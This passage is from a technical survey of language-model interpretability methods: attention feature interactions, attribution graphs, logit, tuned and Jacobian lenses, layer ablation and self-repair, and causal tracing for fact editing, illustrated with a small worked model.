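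In the Aunt Sally example, features that mark the earlier "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle helped draw the heads' attention to it. When Kamath and colleagues removed these features from the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to intervene on 3–10% of all heads, apparently because later heads compensated for the changed ones. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

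Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and a different set did so when they clashed. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model recalled the banana's colour and compared it with the one in the question.

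With this extension, the number of routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so Kamath and colleagues use features of the residual stream at every layer to keep each link one layer long. Links that pass through an MLP are then no longer linear and may hold only near the prompt being studied. The method also shows why a token got a high score, but not directly why the softmax gave it more weight than other tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores in a similar way in two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, using small subspaces of the queries and keys.

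### Small links that matter together

Removing links below a threshold can hide a strong connection made up of many weak ones. Suppose each of the 12 heads in a GPT-2 layer brings information from the same earlier token with an importance of 0.03. Together they account for 0.36 of the new state. Ferrando and Voita remove weak contributions before adding up the heads, so at the threshold of 0.04 they use for one GPT-2 graph, the whole connection would disappear, whereas adding first would keep it. They noticed no significant difference between the two orders in their experiments, so such cases may be rare, but a reader of one graph can't rule them out. Katz and Belinkov similarly warn that the less active neurons they hide could matter, so their graph might be misleading.

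Attribution graphs need heavier pruning, because even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep those that supply about 80% of it, then prune the links in a similar way. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the links. Pruning further makes a graph easier to follow, but the graph then explains less. For another acronym prompt, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the default 55, and 0.58 with 27.

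Ranking by influence also brings back the problem of cancellation, because it ignores signs and gives the most weight to the most likely output. In the worked model, output A has a probability of 88% and output B has 12%. Feature 3 acts only on B, where it accounts for a third of the incoming links, so its influence is 0.12 × 1/3 = 0.04, compared with 0.71 for feature 1 and 0.59 for feature 2. Pruning would therefore remove feature 3 first, even though removing it would lower A's probability from 88% to 73%.

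The graph leaves out inactive features, which matters when a model answers because something has switched off a feature that would have stopped it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Ameisen and colleagues found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". A graph of the Jordan prompt alone would have left out the suppressed features.

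### From one prompt to a general mechanism

Anyone can now make such graphs for popular open models with the free library and interactive viewer on the Neuronpedia website that Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. But each graph describes only one prompt. The acronym graph, for example, shows how the model produced "DAG", and the model may complete other acronyms differently.

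The features in a graph may not carry over from one prompt to another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A box labelled "say during" would therefore contain different features on different prompts, and two graphs with the same labels could describe different parts of the model.

One way to generalise is to drop the activations and draw only the connections between features, which are the same for every prompt. These connections are a kind of virtual weight and have the same drawback as composition scores. Many strong connections join features that are never active together, so those connections have no effect on ordinary text.

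Ameisen and colleagues got clearer results by limiting the graph to one task. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For instance, features that promote a number ending in 5 receive input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8", which extends a pattern from the graph of the single sum 36 + 59. When they had only ordinary text to go by, they mislabelled several features. They took one for "6 + 9", for example, to mean any sum ending in 5. They could correct such mistakes by testing all 10,000 sums, but most of what a language model does can't be tested exhaustively.

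## What word would each layer predict?

Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so researchers can stop a model after any layer, pass the state to the unembedding and see which token ranks highest. A lens is a method that turns an intermediate state into a ranked list of tokens. Using a lens takes much less computation than building an attribution graph, which requires a second trained network, and the results are ordinary words.

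In the worked model, the coordinates of each state are already the logits of A and B.

| State | Logits of A and B | Top token | Its probability | Entropy, in bits | Rank of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0 | A | 73% | 0.84 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 1, 2 | B | 73% | 0.84 | 2 |
| After layer 2 | 3, 2 | A | 73% | 0.84 | 1 |
| After layer 3 | 3, 1 | A | 88% | 0.53 | 1 |

### Reading the grid

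A real prompt has many tokens, so the table becomes a grid, with token positions along one axis and layers along the other. Each cell contains the top token for that layer and position. The cell's colour shows a number, usually a probability, an entropy or a rank.

Probability shows the top token's share of the total. Entropy measures how widely the probabilities spread over the vocabulary, and it is 0 when one token has all of the probability. It does not depend on which token is on top. In the worked model, entropy stays at 0.84 bits until layer 3, so colouring by entropy would hide the two switches between A and B.

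To colour by rank, the user picks a token, and each cell shows that token's place in the list. The user can then follow a token that never reaches first place. A line chart plots this for a single position, with layers on the horizontal axis and rank on the vertical. In the worked model, the line for A would go 1, 2, 1, 1. A logarithmic rank axis suits a real vocabulary, because a move from 10th place to 1st means far more than a move from 20,010th to 20,001st.

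The top token and its rank don't show how large its lead is. When layer 3 doubles token A's lead over token B, the word in the cell and A's rank stay the same. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny contribution can swap their order and make an unimportant layer look decisive.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The oldest of these methods is the logit lens, which a pseudonymous writer called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the model's own final steps to an intermediate state h:

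logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · Norm(h))

W_U is the unembedding. The method needs no training, but it assumes that a direction in the residual stream means the same thing at every depth as it does at the unembedding. This assumption can mislead, as in layer 1 of the worked model, which adds (0, 2). The unembedding would turn this into a higher logit for B, but layer 2 uses the second coordinate to raise the logit for A.

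In 2023, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, added a correction for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U · Norm(Tₗ h + bₗ))

Training adjusts the matrix Tₗ and the offset bₗ to make the result match the model's final prediction, while the model stays frozen. In language models with up to 20 billion parameters, Belrose and colleagues found the tuned lens more predictive and more reliable than the logit lens.

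A lens can match the final prediction well without showing what the state contains. If every training prompt gave the worked model the start state (1, 0), training could set a tuned lens's Tₗ to zero and bₗ to (3, 1). The lens would then match the output perfectly at every layer without using the state. Varied training text prevents this extreme case, but the lens can still rely on anything that correlates with the answer.

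### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, uses gradients to measure the correction instead of training it (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). A Jacobian is a table of gradients, with one for each pair of a coordinate in an earlier state and a coordinate in the final state.

Raising each coordinate in turn by one unit after layer 1 gives the Jacobian for the worked model. Raising the first coordinate raises only the final first coordinate, also by one unit, because no later layer uses it. Raising the second coordinate makes layer 2 add one unit to the first, and layer 3 then removes half of the increase in the second, so the final state gains (1, 0.5).

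A real model has a different Jacobian for every prompt, and a change at one position also affects later positions. Gurnee and colleagues average over both:

Jₗ = average of ∂(final state at position t′) / ∂(state after layer l at position t)

The average covers 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. This gives one square matrix per layer, and the readout is

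Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U · Norm(Jₗ h))

Replacing Jₗ with the identity matrix turns the Jacobian lens into the logit lens. In the worked model, which has no normalisation, the Jacobian lens gives the same logits everywhere.

| State | Jacobian, top row / bottom row | Jacobian × state | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, (1, 0) | (3, 1) / (1, 0.5) | (3, 1) | A |
| After layer 1, (1, 2) | (1, 1) / (0, 0.5) | (3, 1) | A |
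| After layer 2, (3, 2) | (1, 0) / (0, 0.5) | (3, 1) | A |
| After layer 3, (3, 1) | (1, 0) / (0, 1) | (3, 1) | A |

The lens predicts the final output, and its prediction is perfect even before the first layer has run because the worked model is linear. It does not show which layer produced the output. Layer 1 affects the output even though all four entries in the column are A, since skipping it would change the final logits from (3, 1) to (1, 0).

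The two lenses also give different results for layer 1's contribution. The logit lens gives its direct effect on the logits, (0, 2), which favours B. When the effect through layers 2 and 3 is included, as in the Jacobian lens, the total is (2, 1), which favours A.

In a non-linear model, the average can be wrong for a particular prompt. In the earlier example, layer 2 never adds more than 1. If half of the fitting prompts are over that limit, the gradient is 0 for those prompts and 1 for the rest, so the averaged map uses 0.5. When the state after layer 1 is (1, 6), the lens gives (1 + 3, 3) = (4, 3) and ranks A first. The model adds only 1 in layer 2, so it ends at (2, 3) and predicts B.

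This imprecision can help reveal intermediate steps. A state that encodes "spider" leads to the answer "8" only when the prompt asks about legs. Over 1,000 varied prompts, its most consistent effect is probably to make the word "spider" more likely, so the lens can show "spider" before the model has computed "8". Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to skip to the answer on such prompts. They consider it less useful than the other two lenses for looking at intermediate steps, even though it predicts the output well.

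### Words that are not predictions

The Jacobian covers later positions as well as the current one, so the top token in a cell may not be a prediction of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. In the middle of "crookedly", the top token was "orange" across a range of layers, and it changed to "edly", the next piece of the word, only in the last few. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, also warns against treating a word in the readout as a word the model is outputting.

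A typical grid from this lens therefore has three zones. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are noisy and mostly impossible to interpret. The middle layers show words related to the task, and the last few show the next token. The logit lens agrees closely with the Jacobian lens in the last several layers and differs from it more in earlier layers.

Line charts of rank are most informative when a problem has several steps. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the final token, the intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49 all rank low through the first third of the model, then rise together until they separate around layer 71. The number 21 reaches the top rank first, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Using patching, Gurnee and colleagues also found that the numbers affect the computation at these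 depths.

The layer numbers in this chart are percentages of the model's depth. Gurnee and colleagues sample 25 evenly spaced layers and renumber them from 0 to 100, so "eight layers" means 8% of the depth, or about two sampled points. The order of the steps is clear, but with so few sampled points the chart cannot show how sharply one step ends and the next begins.

This looks like the step-by-step computation that Csordás and colleagues did not find in Llama 3.1 70B, but the two results may be compatible. The steps in Opus 4.5 appear in late layers at the final token, and an influence map for future tokens leaves out what late layers do there. The models also differ, and one sum does not show how Claude does arithmetic in general.

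### Does the model use the words in the grid?

A readable word could be a by-product that no later layer uses. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues change the state and let the model continue. Each token has a lens vector at each layer, which is the direction that makes the token more likely on average. In a swap, they measure how much of each of two lens vectors a state contains, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the state unchanged.

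Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and "spider" appears in the middle layers. Replacing the intermediate concept "spider" with "ant" changes the answer to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping intermediate concepts such as "spider" takes effect earlier in the model than swapping answers such as "8" directly, by a median of about 17% of the depth. This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate concept to get the answer, and that the swap isn't simply replacing some of "8" that the lens vector for "spider" might already contain.

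The lens picks out a small part of the state. Gurnee and colleagues used average states, without the lens, to build a representation of each intermediate concept. They then split each representation into a part made of a few lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed it as intended on 28%, and on 6% when the lens part was kept from changing in response.

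Other experiments show that a word can appear in the grid without affecting the model's output, so reading the grid without intervening can't establish whether the model uses the word. With a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared about equally often in the readouts for four tasks: naming the language, answering a question that depended on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continuing the passage, and saying whether the passage switched languages partway through. An intervention that swapped "Spanish" for "French" changed the answers to the first two tasks, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence.

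A word can also be missing from the grid even when the model has the information. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no number tokens appeared in the readout. They appeared when the prompt asked how long the lines were, and a swap then changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke the lines.

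Another limit is that the lens can only show concepts that correspond to a single token. In a further test, swaps worked well for countries but poorly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the model handles small numbers elsewhere or represents them in directions that don't match the lens vectors.

### Tests by outsiders

An outside researcher who reviewed the paper at Anthropic's request found the evidence for stored intermediate results convincing, especially the swaps and the ordered arithmetic steps. The reviewer regards the Jacobian lens as a rough approximation that will miss some concepts and show others that are not there, and so considers it a good source of hypotheses about what a model is doing but a weaker way to confirm them.

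The reviewer's team also reproduced several of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts instead of 1,000. But on some questions, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the two steps were not always clearly separate. The team also found that a model's vocabulary affects what the lens can show. Qwen has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and these appeared on ambiguous sentences, including lines of verse that at first looked like prose. A model without such tokens could do the same processing without any sign of it appearing in the grid.

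The most negative result for the Jacobian lens comes from a self-described beginner who compared it with the logit lens on GPT-2. For each of 60 prompts, the test took the model's top prediction and checked how each lens ranked that token at every earlier layer. The logit lens gave the better median rank at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one, with the remaining layer practically a tie (221 and 220). In the early layers of the small model, the Jacobian lens ranked the token in the thousands, while the logit lens never ranked it below 43rd.

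A shortage of data is an unlikely explanation. This replication fitted the lens on only 30 sequences, but refitting it on 150 changed almost nothing, and according to the review, Anthropic found that 10 prompts worked nearly as well as 1,000. A simple coding error also seems unlikely, because the gradients matched a direct numerical check.

The choice of test explains part of the result, because recovering the next token is not the main purpose of the Jacobian lens. A lens that showed "spider" instead of "8" would lose points. The beginner therefore also scored the lenses on the five tokens after the next position, where the Jacobian lens should have had an advantage, but it lost there too. The logit lens is known to work well on GPT-2, so this model may be a favourable case for it. The result shows that the Jacobian lens is not better for every model and purpose, but it doesn't contradict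 the interventions on Claude.

The start of the text caused part of the problem. When the beginner left the first 32 positions out of the fit, the average rank in the early layers improved from 8,320 to 408, though the lens was still much worse than the logit lens. The first token's massive activations could have been distorting the averaged gradients.

The same experiments show that a good rank can be misleading. Both lenses include a constant term that favours common tokens (its correlation with the logarithm of token frequency was 0.66). Without this term, the logit lens's median rank at the lowest layer worsened from 43 to 910, so much of its early-layer success came from favouring common tokens. In another trial, the beginner kept only the largest 1% of the Jacobian's entries, and the Jacobian lens then outperformed the logit lens at 7 of the 11 layers. However, its top tokens were almost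 all filler, such as commas and spaces, and only nine different ones appeared across the 60 prompts. The remaining entries came from two of the oversized coordinates that also inflate cosine similarities in GPT-2.

### Can a better lens read the early layers?

The noise in the first third of the layers may mean that those layers don't yet contain anything resembling a word, or that the lens fails to decode what is there. *R-lens*, a post on the Alignment Forum, supports the second explanation by changing only how the gradients are computed.

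Ordinary gradients give odd results when used to divide an output among its causes. Suppose the gate in a gated MLP has a value of 3 and the other branch a value of 2, so their product is 6. Multiplying each value by its gradient gives 3 × 2 = 6 for the gate and 2 × 3 = 6 for the other branch, 12 in total. The R-lens gives each branch half, so the shares add up to 6. It also treats the number by which normalisation divides the state as a constant. Otherwise, lengthening the state would seem to have no effect, because normalisation cancels the change. The errors from ordinary gradients can build up over dozens of layers on the way back from the output, which would explain why the early readouts are the worst.

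In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens shows "Japan" on the word "sushi" from layer 2, while the Jacobian lens shows it from layer 14. In a question about Michael Jordan's sport, the R-lens shows "basketball" on the word "Jordan" at layer 4, compared with layer 20 for the Jacobian lens. The improvement was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the biggest model tested, and absent in the smallest models.

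The layer at which a word first appears in a grid therefore depends partly on the lens. Someone using the Jacobian lens might conclude that the model retrieves Japan at layer 14, when the information was already readable at layer 2. The model may not yet be using a word when it becomes readable. But in nearly all the models, removing the R-lens directions for the intermediate concept lowered accuracy on 30 two-step questions more than removing the Jacobian lens directions did.

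Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a further lens, the J++ lens, which Anthropic announced in October 2026. Very noisy gradients at some positions in the fitting text spoil the average, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey group the states at each layer into clusters and compute a Jacobian for each cluster. They then combine the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. They also use the R-lens gradients. The result is still one matrix per layer, and they report that it reveals intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens.

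Ayonrinde and Lindsey also filter out spurious tokens after the readout. A tidy J++ grid is therefore partly the product of editing, and the absence of nonsense words is not evidence that the lens has decoded the state correctly. They present the work as a preliminary note rather than a mature paper.

A common test would help compare the many lens variants. The survey *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) recommends WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for lenses meant to show the concepts a model is working with. Predicting the next token and finding an unstated intermediate result are different tasks, and the GPT-2 comparison shows why a single score for "the best lens" would mean little.

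### Do all layers use the same coordinates?

The Jacobian and tuned lenses exist because the logit lens seemed to fail in early layers. The supposed reason for this failure was that the model encodes concepts differently at different depths. Shone and Dunlap complicate this explanation in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026). They looked at what individual neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them, and found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They tested this by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers.

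One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. An automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

Even when all layers use the same coordinates, the logit lens may not predict the model's final output. Every layer of the worked model writes in the same two coordinates, whose meaning never changes, yet the logit lens gives B after layer 1 and the model ends with A. The prediction differs because later layers change it, not because layer 1 uses a different code. In a real model, either could cause an early readout to differ from the output, and the grid alone doesn't distinguish them. Moving a contribution to another layer, as Shone and Dunlap did, tests more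 directly whether the code has changed.

### Similarity maps of the lenses themselves

Each layer has its own set of lens vectors, and a plot can also show how similar these sets are. Elie's *J-space, open models* compares them using CKA, which compares how the vectors are arranged and ignores rotation. For each layer, the page makes a table of the dot products between every pair of lens vectors for 4,096 common tokens. The colour of each cell in the plot shows how similar two layers' tables are.

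The examples here are vocabulary tokens, whereas in an ordinary CKA map they are states from a set of texts. A bright cell means that two layers relate tokens to each other in similar ways, not that the model is in similar states at those layers. (The worked model is too small for such a map. With only two tokens, every pair of layers would score 1 once the average is subtracted.)

For Qwen3-1.7B, the map has a block near the input, a long block in the middle and a small block near the output, resembling the three zones of the Jacobian lens grid. For comparison, two separate fits of the lens to the same model score about 0.997, and two different models at matching depths score about 0.5 to 0.7. Neighbouring layers should look alike anyway, because their Jacobians differ by the effect of a single layer. The borders between the blocks are therefore more informative than the brightness inside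 them.

An AI model, Claude Fable, wrote most of the page and ran the experiments almost autonomously. Elie describes everything except an opening message as "vibe coded" and claims no expertise in the field. The data behind the page's charts is published, so others can check the findings, which need checking more than most.

The borders also depend on the lens. On Qwen 3.6 27B, *R-lens* reports four to five bands with the Jacobian lens but only two to three with its own. The model is the same in both cases, so the bands cannot all mark real phases of processing. Some of the extra borders may come from noise in the early layers, which the R-lens reduces.

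Elie's page also measures how far ahead in the text a small change to the state affects the output. In six open models, the effect at the next position was at most a quarter of the immediate effect, and only 3–6% of it for changes in the deepest layers. This agrees with the influence maps, in which late layers mostly affect the current prediction. In the two models remeasured with sequences of 4,096 tokens, the effect of middle layers no longer stayed almost constant from 12 to 96 tokens ahead, as it had seemed to in the first measurements with 128-token sequences.

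## How much does each layer change the generated text?

A lens shows which word a model would choose after each layer, but not how much each layer affects the final choice. Researchers measure that effect by attribution or intervention, and the two methods can disagree even about whether a layer makes a given word more or less likely.

### A bar for each layer

Direct logit attribution divides up the lead that one token has over another. The usual display is a bar chart with one bar per layer, which points up if the layer favours the first token and down if it favours the second. If u_A and u_B are the unembedding's vectors for tokens A and B, and cₗ is the contribution of layer l, then

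direct contribution to A's lead = (u_A − u_B) · cₗ / σ

Here σ is the number the final normalisation divides the state by, held fixed at its value from the ordinary run. The chart uses the difference between two logits because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so a layer that raises the logits of A and B equally gets no bar.

The table compares each part's direct contribution to A's lead of 2 in the worked model with the effect of removing that part, including how the later layers' outputs change in response.

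| Part | Direct contribution to A's lead | Final state without it | Lead without it | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start state | +1 | (0, 0) | 0 | +2 |
| Layer 1 | −2 | (1, 0) | 1 | +1 |
| Layer 2 | +2 | (1, 1) | 0 | +2 |
| Layer 3 | +1 | (3, 2) | 1 | +1 |

Layer 1 has a long downward bar in a chart of direct contributions. Yet skipping it lowers A's lead from 2 to 1, because layer 2 turns layer 1's output into support for A. The direct contributions add up to the lead of 2, while the total effects add up to 6. Removing one part also disables others, so the total effects count the same support several times.

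McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, drew both kinds of chart for Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer Google DeepMind model, using 1,209 factual prompts. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, a more extreme version of the pattern for layer 1 here. One reason is that a layer can directly affect the next-word logits only through what it adds at the last token. What it adds at earlier tokens, such as a person's name, can affect those logits only through attention, so a bar chart for the last token leaves it out.

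For most layers and prompts, however, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. This is odd, because removing a layer should remove its direct contribution and perhaps also disrupt later layers.

### Why removing a layer can do so little

The explanation is self-repair, in which later layers make up for part of what was removed. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention sublayer 18 with its output from other prompts, attention sublayer 20 raised the predicted token's logit more than before. Late MLPs that normally lower that logit also lowered it less. For the middle layers, these reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Self-repair occurred even though the model had trained without dropout, a suspected cause that randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

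Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the effect as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the removed part's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the worked model, layer 1 contributes 2 to B's logit, but skipping it lowers the logit by only 1, so self-repair is −1 − (−2) = 1. This happens because layer 3 normally subtracts half of what layer 1 wrote, and without layer 1 it has nothing to subtract.

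Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from several models on ordinary text and found self-repair in many later layers. It was very uneven. The same head could be fully compensated on one token and hardly at all on the next, and sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the removal. Even heads with no layers after them seemed to be repaired, which they traced to the final normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the state, so normalisation divides it by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows:

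change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

S and S′ are the divisors before and after the removal. Suppose the old logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a drop of about 2% in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair, and doubt that the rest has a single clear mechanism.

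Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. In their account, nothing switches on after a removal. Some later components oppose the removed signal all along, and removing the signal merely ends their opposition, as with layer 3 in the worked model. To test this, they varied the signal gradually. Four models judged factual statements true or false, and one or two neurons in each carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to a dose λ, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later component supported the verdict:

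support(λ) = own part + γ × λ

Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, negative for 52 and positive for 16. A component that responds only to damage should instead stay flat until the signal drops below some level. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at two held-out doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In the worked model, multiplying layer 1's contribution by λ makes layer 3 add −λ to B's logit, which is a line with a slope of −1.

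This is good evidence against an emergency mechanism in the components tested. However, those components came from a list of ones whose output vectors promote or suppress words for "true" and "false", and the main experiments cover one task. Ahmad and colleagues also attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation, far below the 30% estimated for heads on general text. The two figures come from different interventions, so both could be right.

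A short bar in a chart of total effects may mean that the layer does little, or that later layers compensate when it is removed. Plotting the layers' direct contributions alongside helps to tell these cases apart.

### Skipping and swapping layers

A skip curve shows the model's score with each layer removed in turn, plotted against the layer's number. It tests whether the model depends on that layer. A swap curve shows the score after neighbouring layers are exchanged. Both layers still run, so it tests whether their order matters.

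The curve's shape depends on the score used. Skipping layer 3 of the worked model leaves A as the top token, so an accuracy curve would show no effect, but a loss curve would, because loss depends on the probability of the correct token.

In the tuned lens paper, Belrose and colleagues reported that only the first layer was crucial and that deleting any other had an almost imperceptible effect. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) later tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on a million tokens of text. The models generally kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy when layers were deleted or swapped. Intervening on the first layer was again catastrophic and made the model spread its probability over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers was about as bad in Pythia but mostly harmless in GPT-2.

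In the middle layers, swapping neighbours did less damage than deleting a layer. This suggests that many neighbouring middle layers do not depend heavily on each other's output. Swapping can do more damage than deleting when a layer does depend on the one before it. In the worked model, running layer 2 before layer 1 leaves layer 2 with nothing to read and reduces A's lead to 0, whereas skipping layer 1 leaves a lead of 1.

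*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) scored pairs of layers by how much the model's predictions changed when one layer was replaced with a copy of the other, and when the two were swapped. In Qwen3-8B, deleting layers chosen by the swap scores did several times less damage than deleting layers chosen by the replacement scores. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two scores worked equally well. CKA similarity maps were a worse guide than swap scores in Qwen3-8B, where deleting the layer picked by CKA raised perplexity by 9.6%, compared with 2.5% for the layer picked by swapping.

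Removing or repeating several layers at once reveals boundaries between layers that skipping one layer at a time can miss. In a 36-layer model, *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that accuracy collapsed when a skipped or repeated block spanned layer 6. Skipping blocks beyond layer 25 had little effect on accuracy, and running layers 18 to 22 twice improved it without retraining.

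The depth-grown models of Kapl and colleagues show how much such curves depend on training. MIDAS models are grown by copying the middle block of four layers, and LIDAS models by copying the four layers around the exact middle. Kapl and colleagues swapped neighbouring blocks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 layers and tested the models on two tasks. In Lambada, the model has to give the last word of a passage. In variable assignment, it has to give the value of a variable after a list such as "o=23, k=3".

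Before any swap, the three models with 1.7 billion parameters scored similarly on Lambada (50.1% for the conventional model, 50.8% for MIDAS and 51.4% for LIDAS). On the maths version of variable assignment, where chance is 20%, the conventional model scored 48.8%, MIDAS 62.0% and LIDAS 68.8%. Swapping single layers hardly affected any of them, except near the input. As the swapped blocks got larger, the conventional model deteriorated quickly, while MIDAS and LIDAS lost relatively little up to a block size of four. Swapping the middle blocks of eight reduced the conventional model to chance, but MIDAS and LIDAS stayed above it.

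Skipping late layers did more harm in the grown models than in the conventional model, and so did reversing the order of four consecutive layers, especially across the border between two copied blocks. The grown models are therefore not more robust in general. Training seems to have made their blocks interchangeable, but the layers within each block still have to run in order. Smaller models with 360 million parameters reacted to swaps and reversals in much the same way, although other signs that they used more of their depth were less consistent.

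### Copying a state from one run into another

Skip and swap curves have one value per layer, so they cannot show at which token a layer's work matters. Activation patching adds that dimension by copying a state from one run into another. Its best-known form is causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues developed to find where a model recalls a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

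1. Run the model normally and store the state at every token and layer. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer overwrite the state with the stored one. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability comes back, and colour the cell for that token and layer accordingly.

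As a formula, the share that comes back is

restored share = (p_patched − p_noisy) / (p_clean − p_noisy)

A value of 1 means that this single state was enough to recover the answer, and 0 means it made no difference.

The worked model needs a second token for such a map. Let the first token start at (1, 0) and the second at (0, 0), and let layer 2 read the second coordinate of the first token instead of its own. The second token then ends at (2, 0), so A leads by 2. Setting the first token's start to (0, 0) takes the place of the noise and brings the lead to 0. Copying states back one at a time restores these shares of the lead:

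| State copied | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second token | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The bright cells move from the first token to the second at layer 2, which is where attention carries the information across.

Real maps are blurrier, partly because researchers restore several neighbouring layers together. Restoring one layer's MLP output often has little effect, so Hase and colleagues restore ten layers at a time in their Seattle map and five in most of their analysis. A cell at layer 15 may therefore be bright because of layer 12 or 18. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found the strongest effects at the last token of the subject in GPT-J, two Qwen models and a Llama model. In GPT-J, the depth varied with how the prompt expressed a rule. Effects peaked in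 layers 2–4 for formulas and descriptions, and in layers 13–15 for concrete instances.

The peak can also move when only the wording changes. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) used *KnowledgeDebugger*, a visual tool for tracing and editing facts, to trace the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three phrasings. The peak was at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the phrasing. These are a few chosen examples, but they make a single map poor evidence for where a model stores a fact.

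### Is the brightest layer the best one to edit?

Causal tracing became popular partly because people hoped it would show where to change a model. The editing method ROME rewrites a fact by altering the down matrix of one MLP, and its designers chose that MLP using averaged tracing results. Hase and colleagues used 652 facts that GPT-J knew to test whether tracing a particular fact indicates the best layer for editing it. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

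The gap between these figures partly reflects how easy the edits were. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, models and datasets. Even in a variant of the task designed to resemble causal tracing, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

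The two-token model shows why this can happen. Layer 3 adds nothing at the second token in either run, so copying its contribution restores nothing. But rewriting layer 3 to add twice the first coordinate to the second would change the final state from (2, 0) to (2, 4) and give B the highest score. Tracing is meant to find the layers that carry the fact in normal use, but an edit can override the fact at any later point. Benz and colleagues saw signs of this in GPT-2 XL. After an edit that changed Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was the top lens readout from layer 24, while in the unedited model words related to South Africa had first appeared at layer 39.

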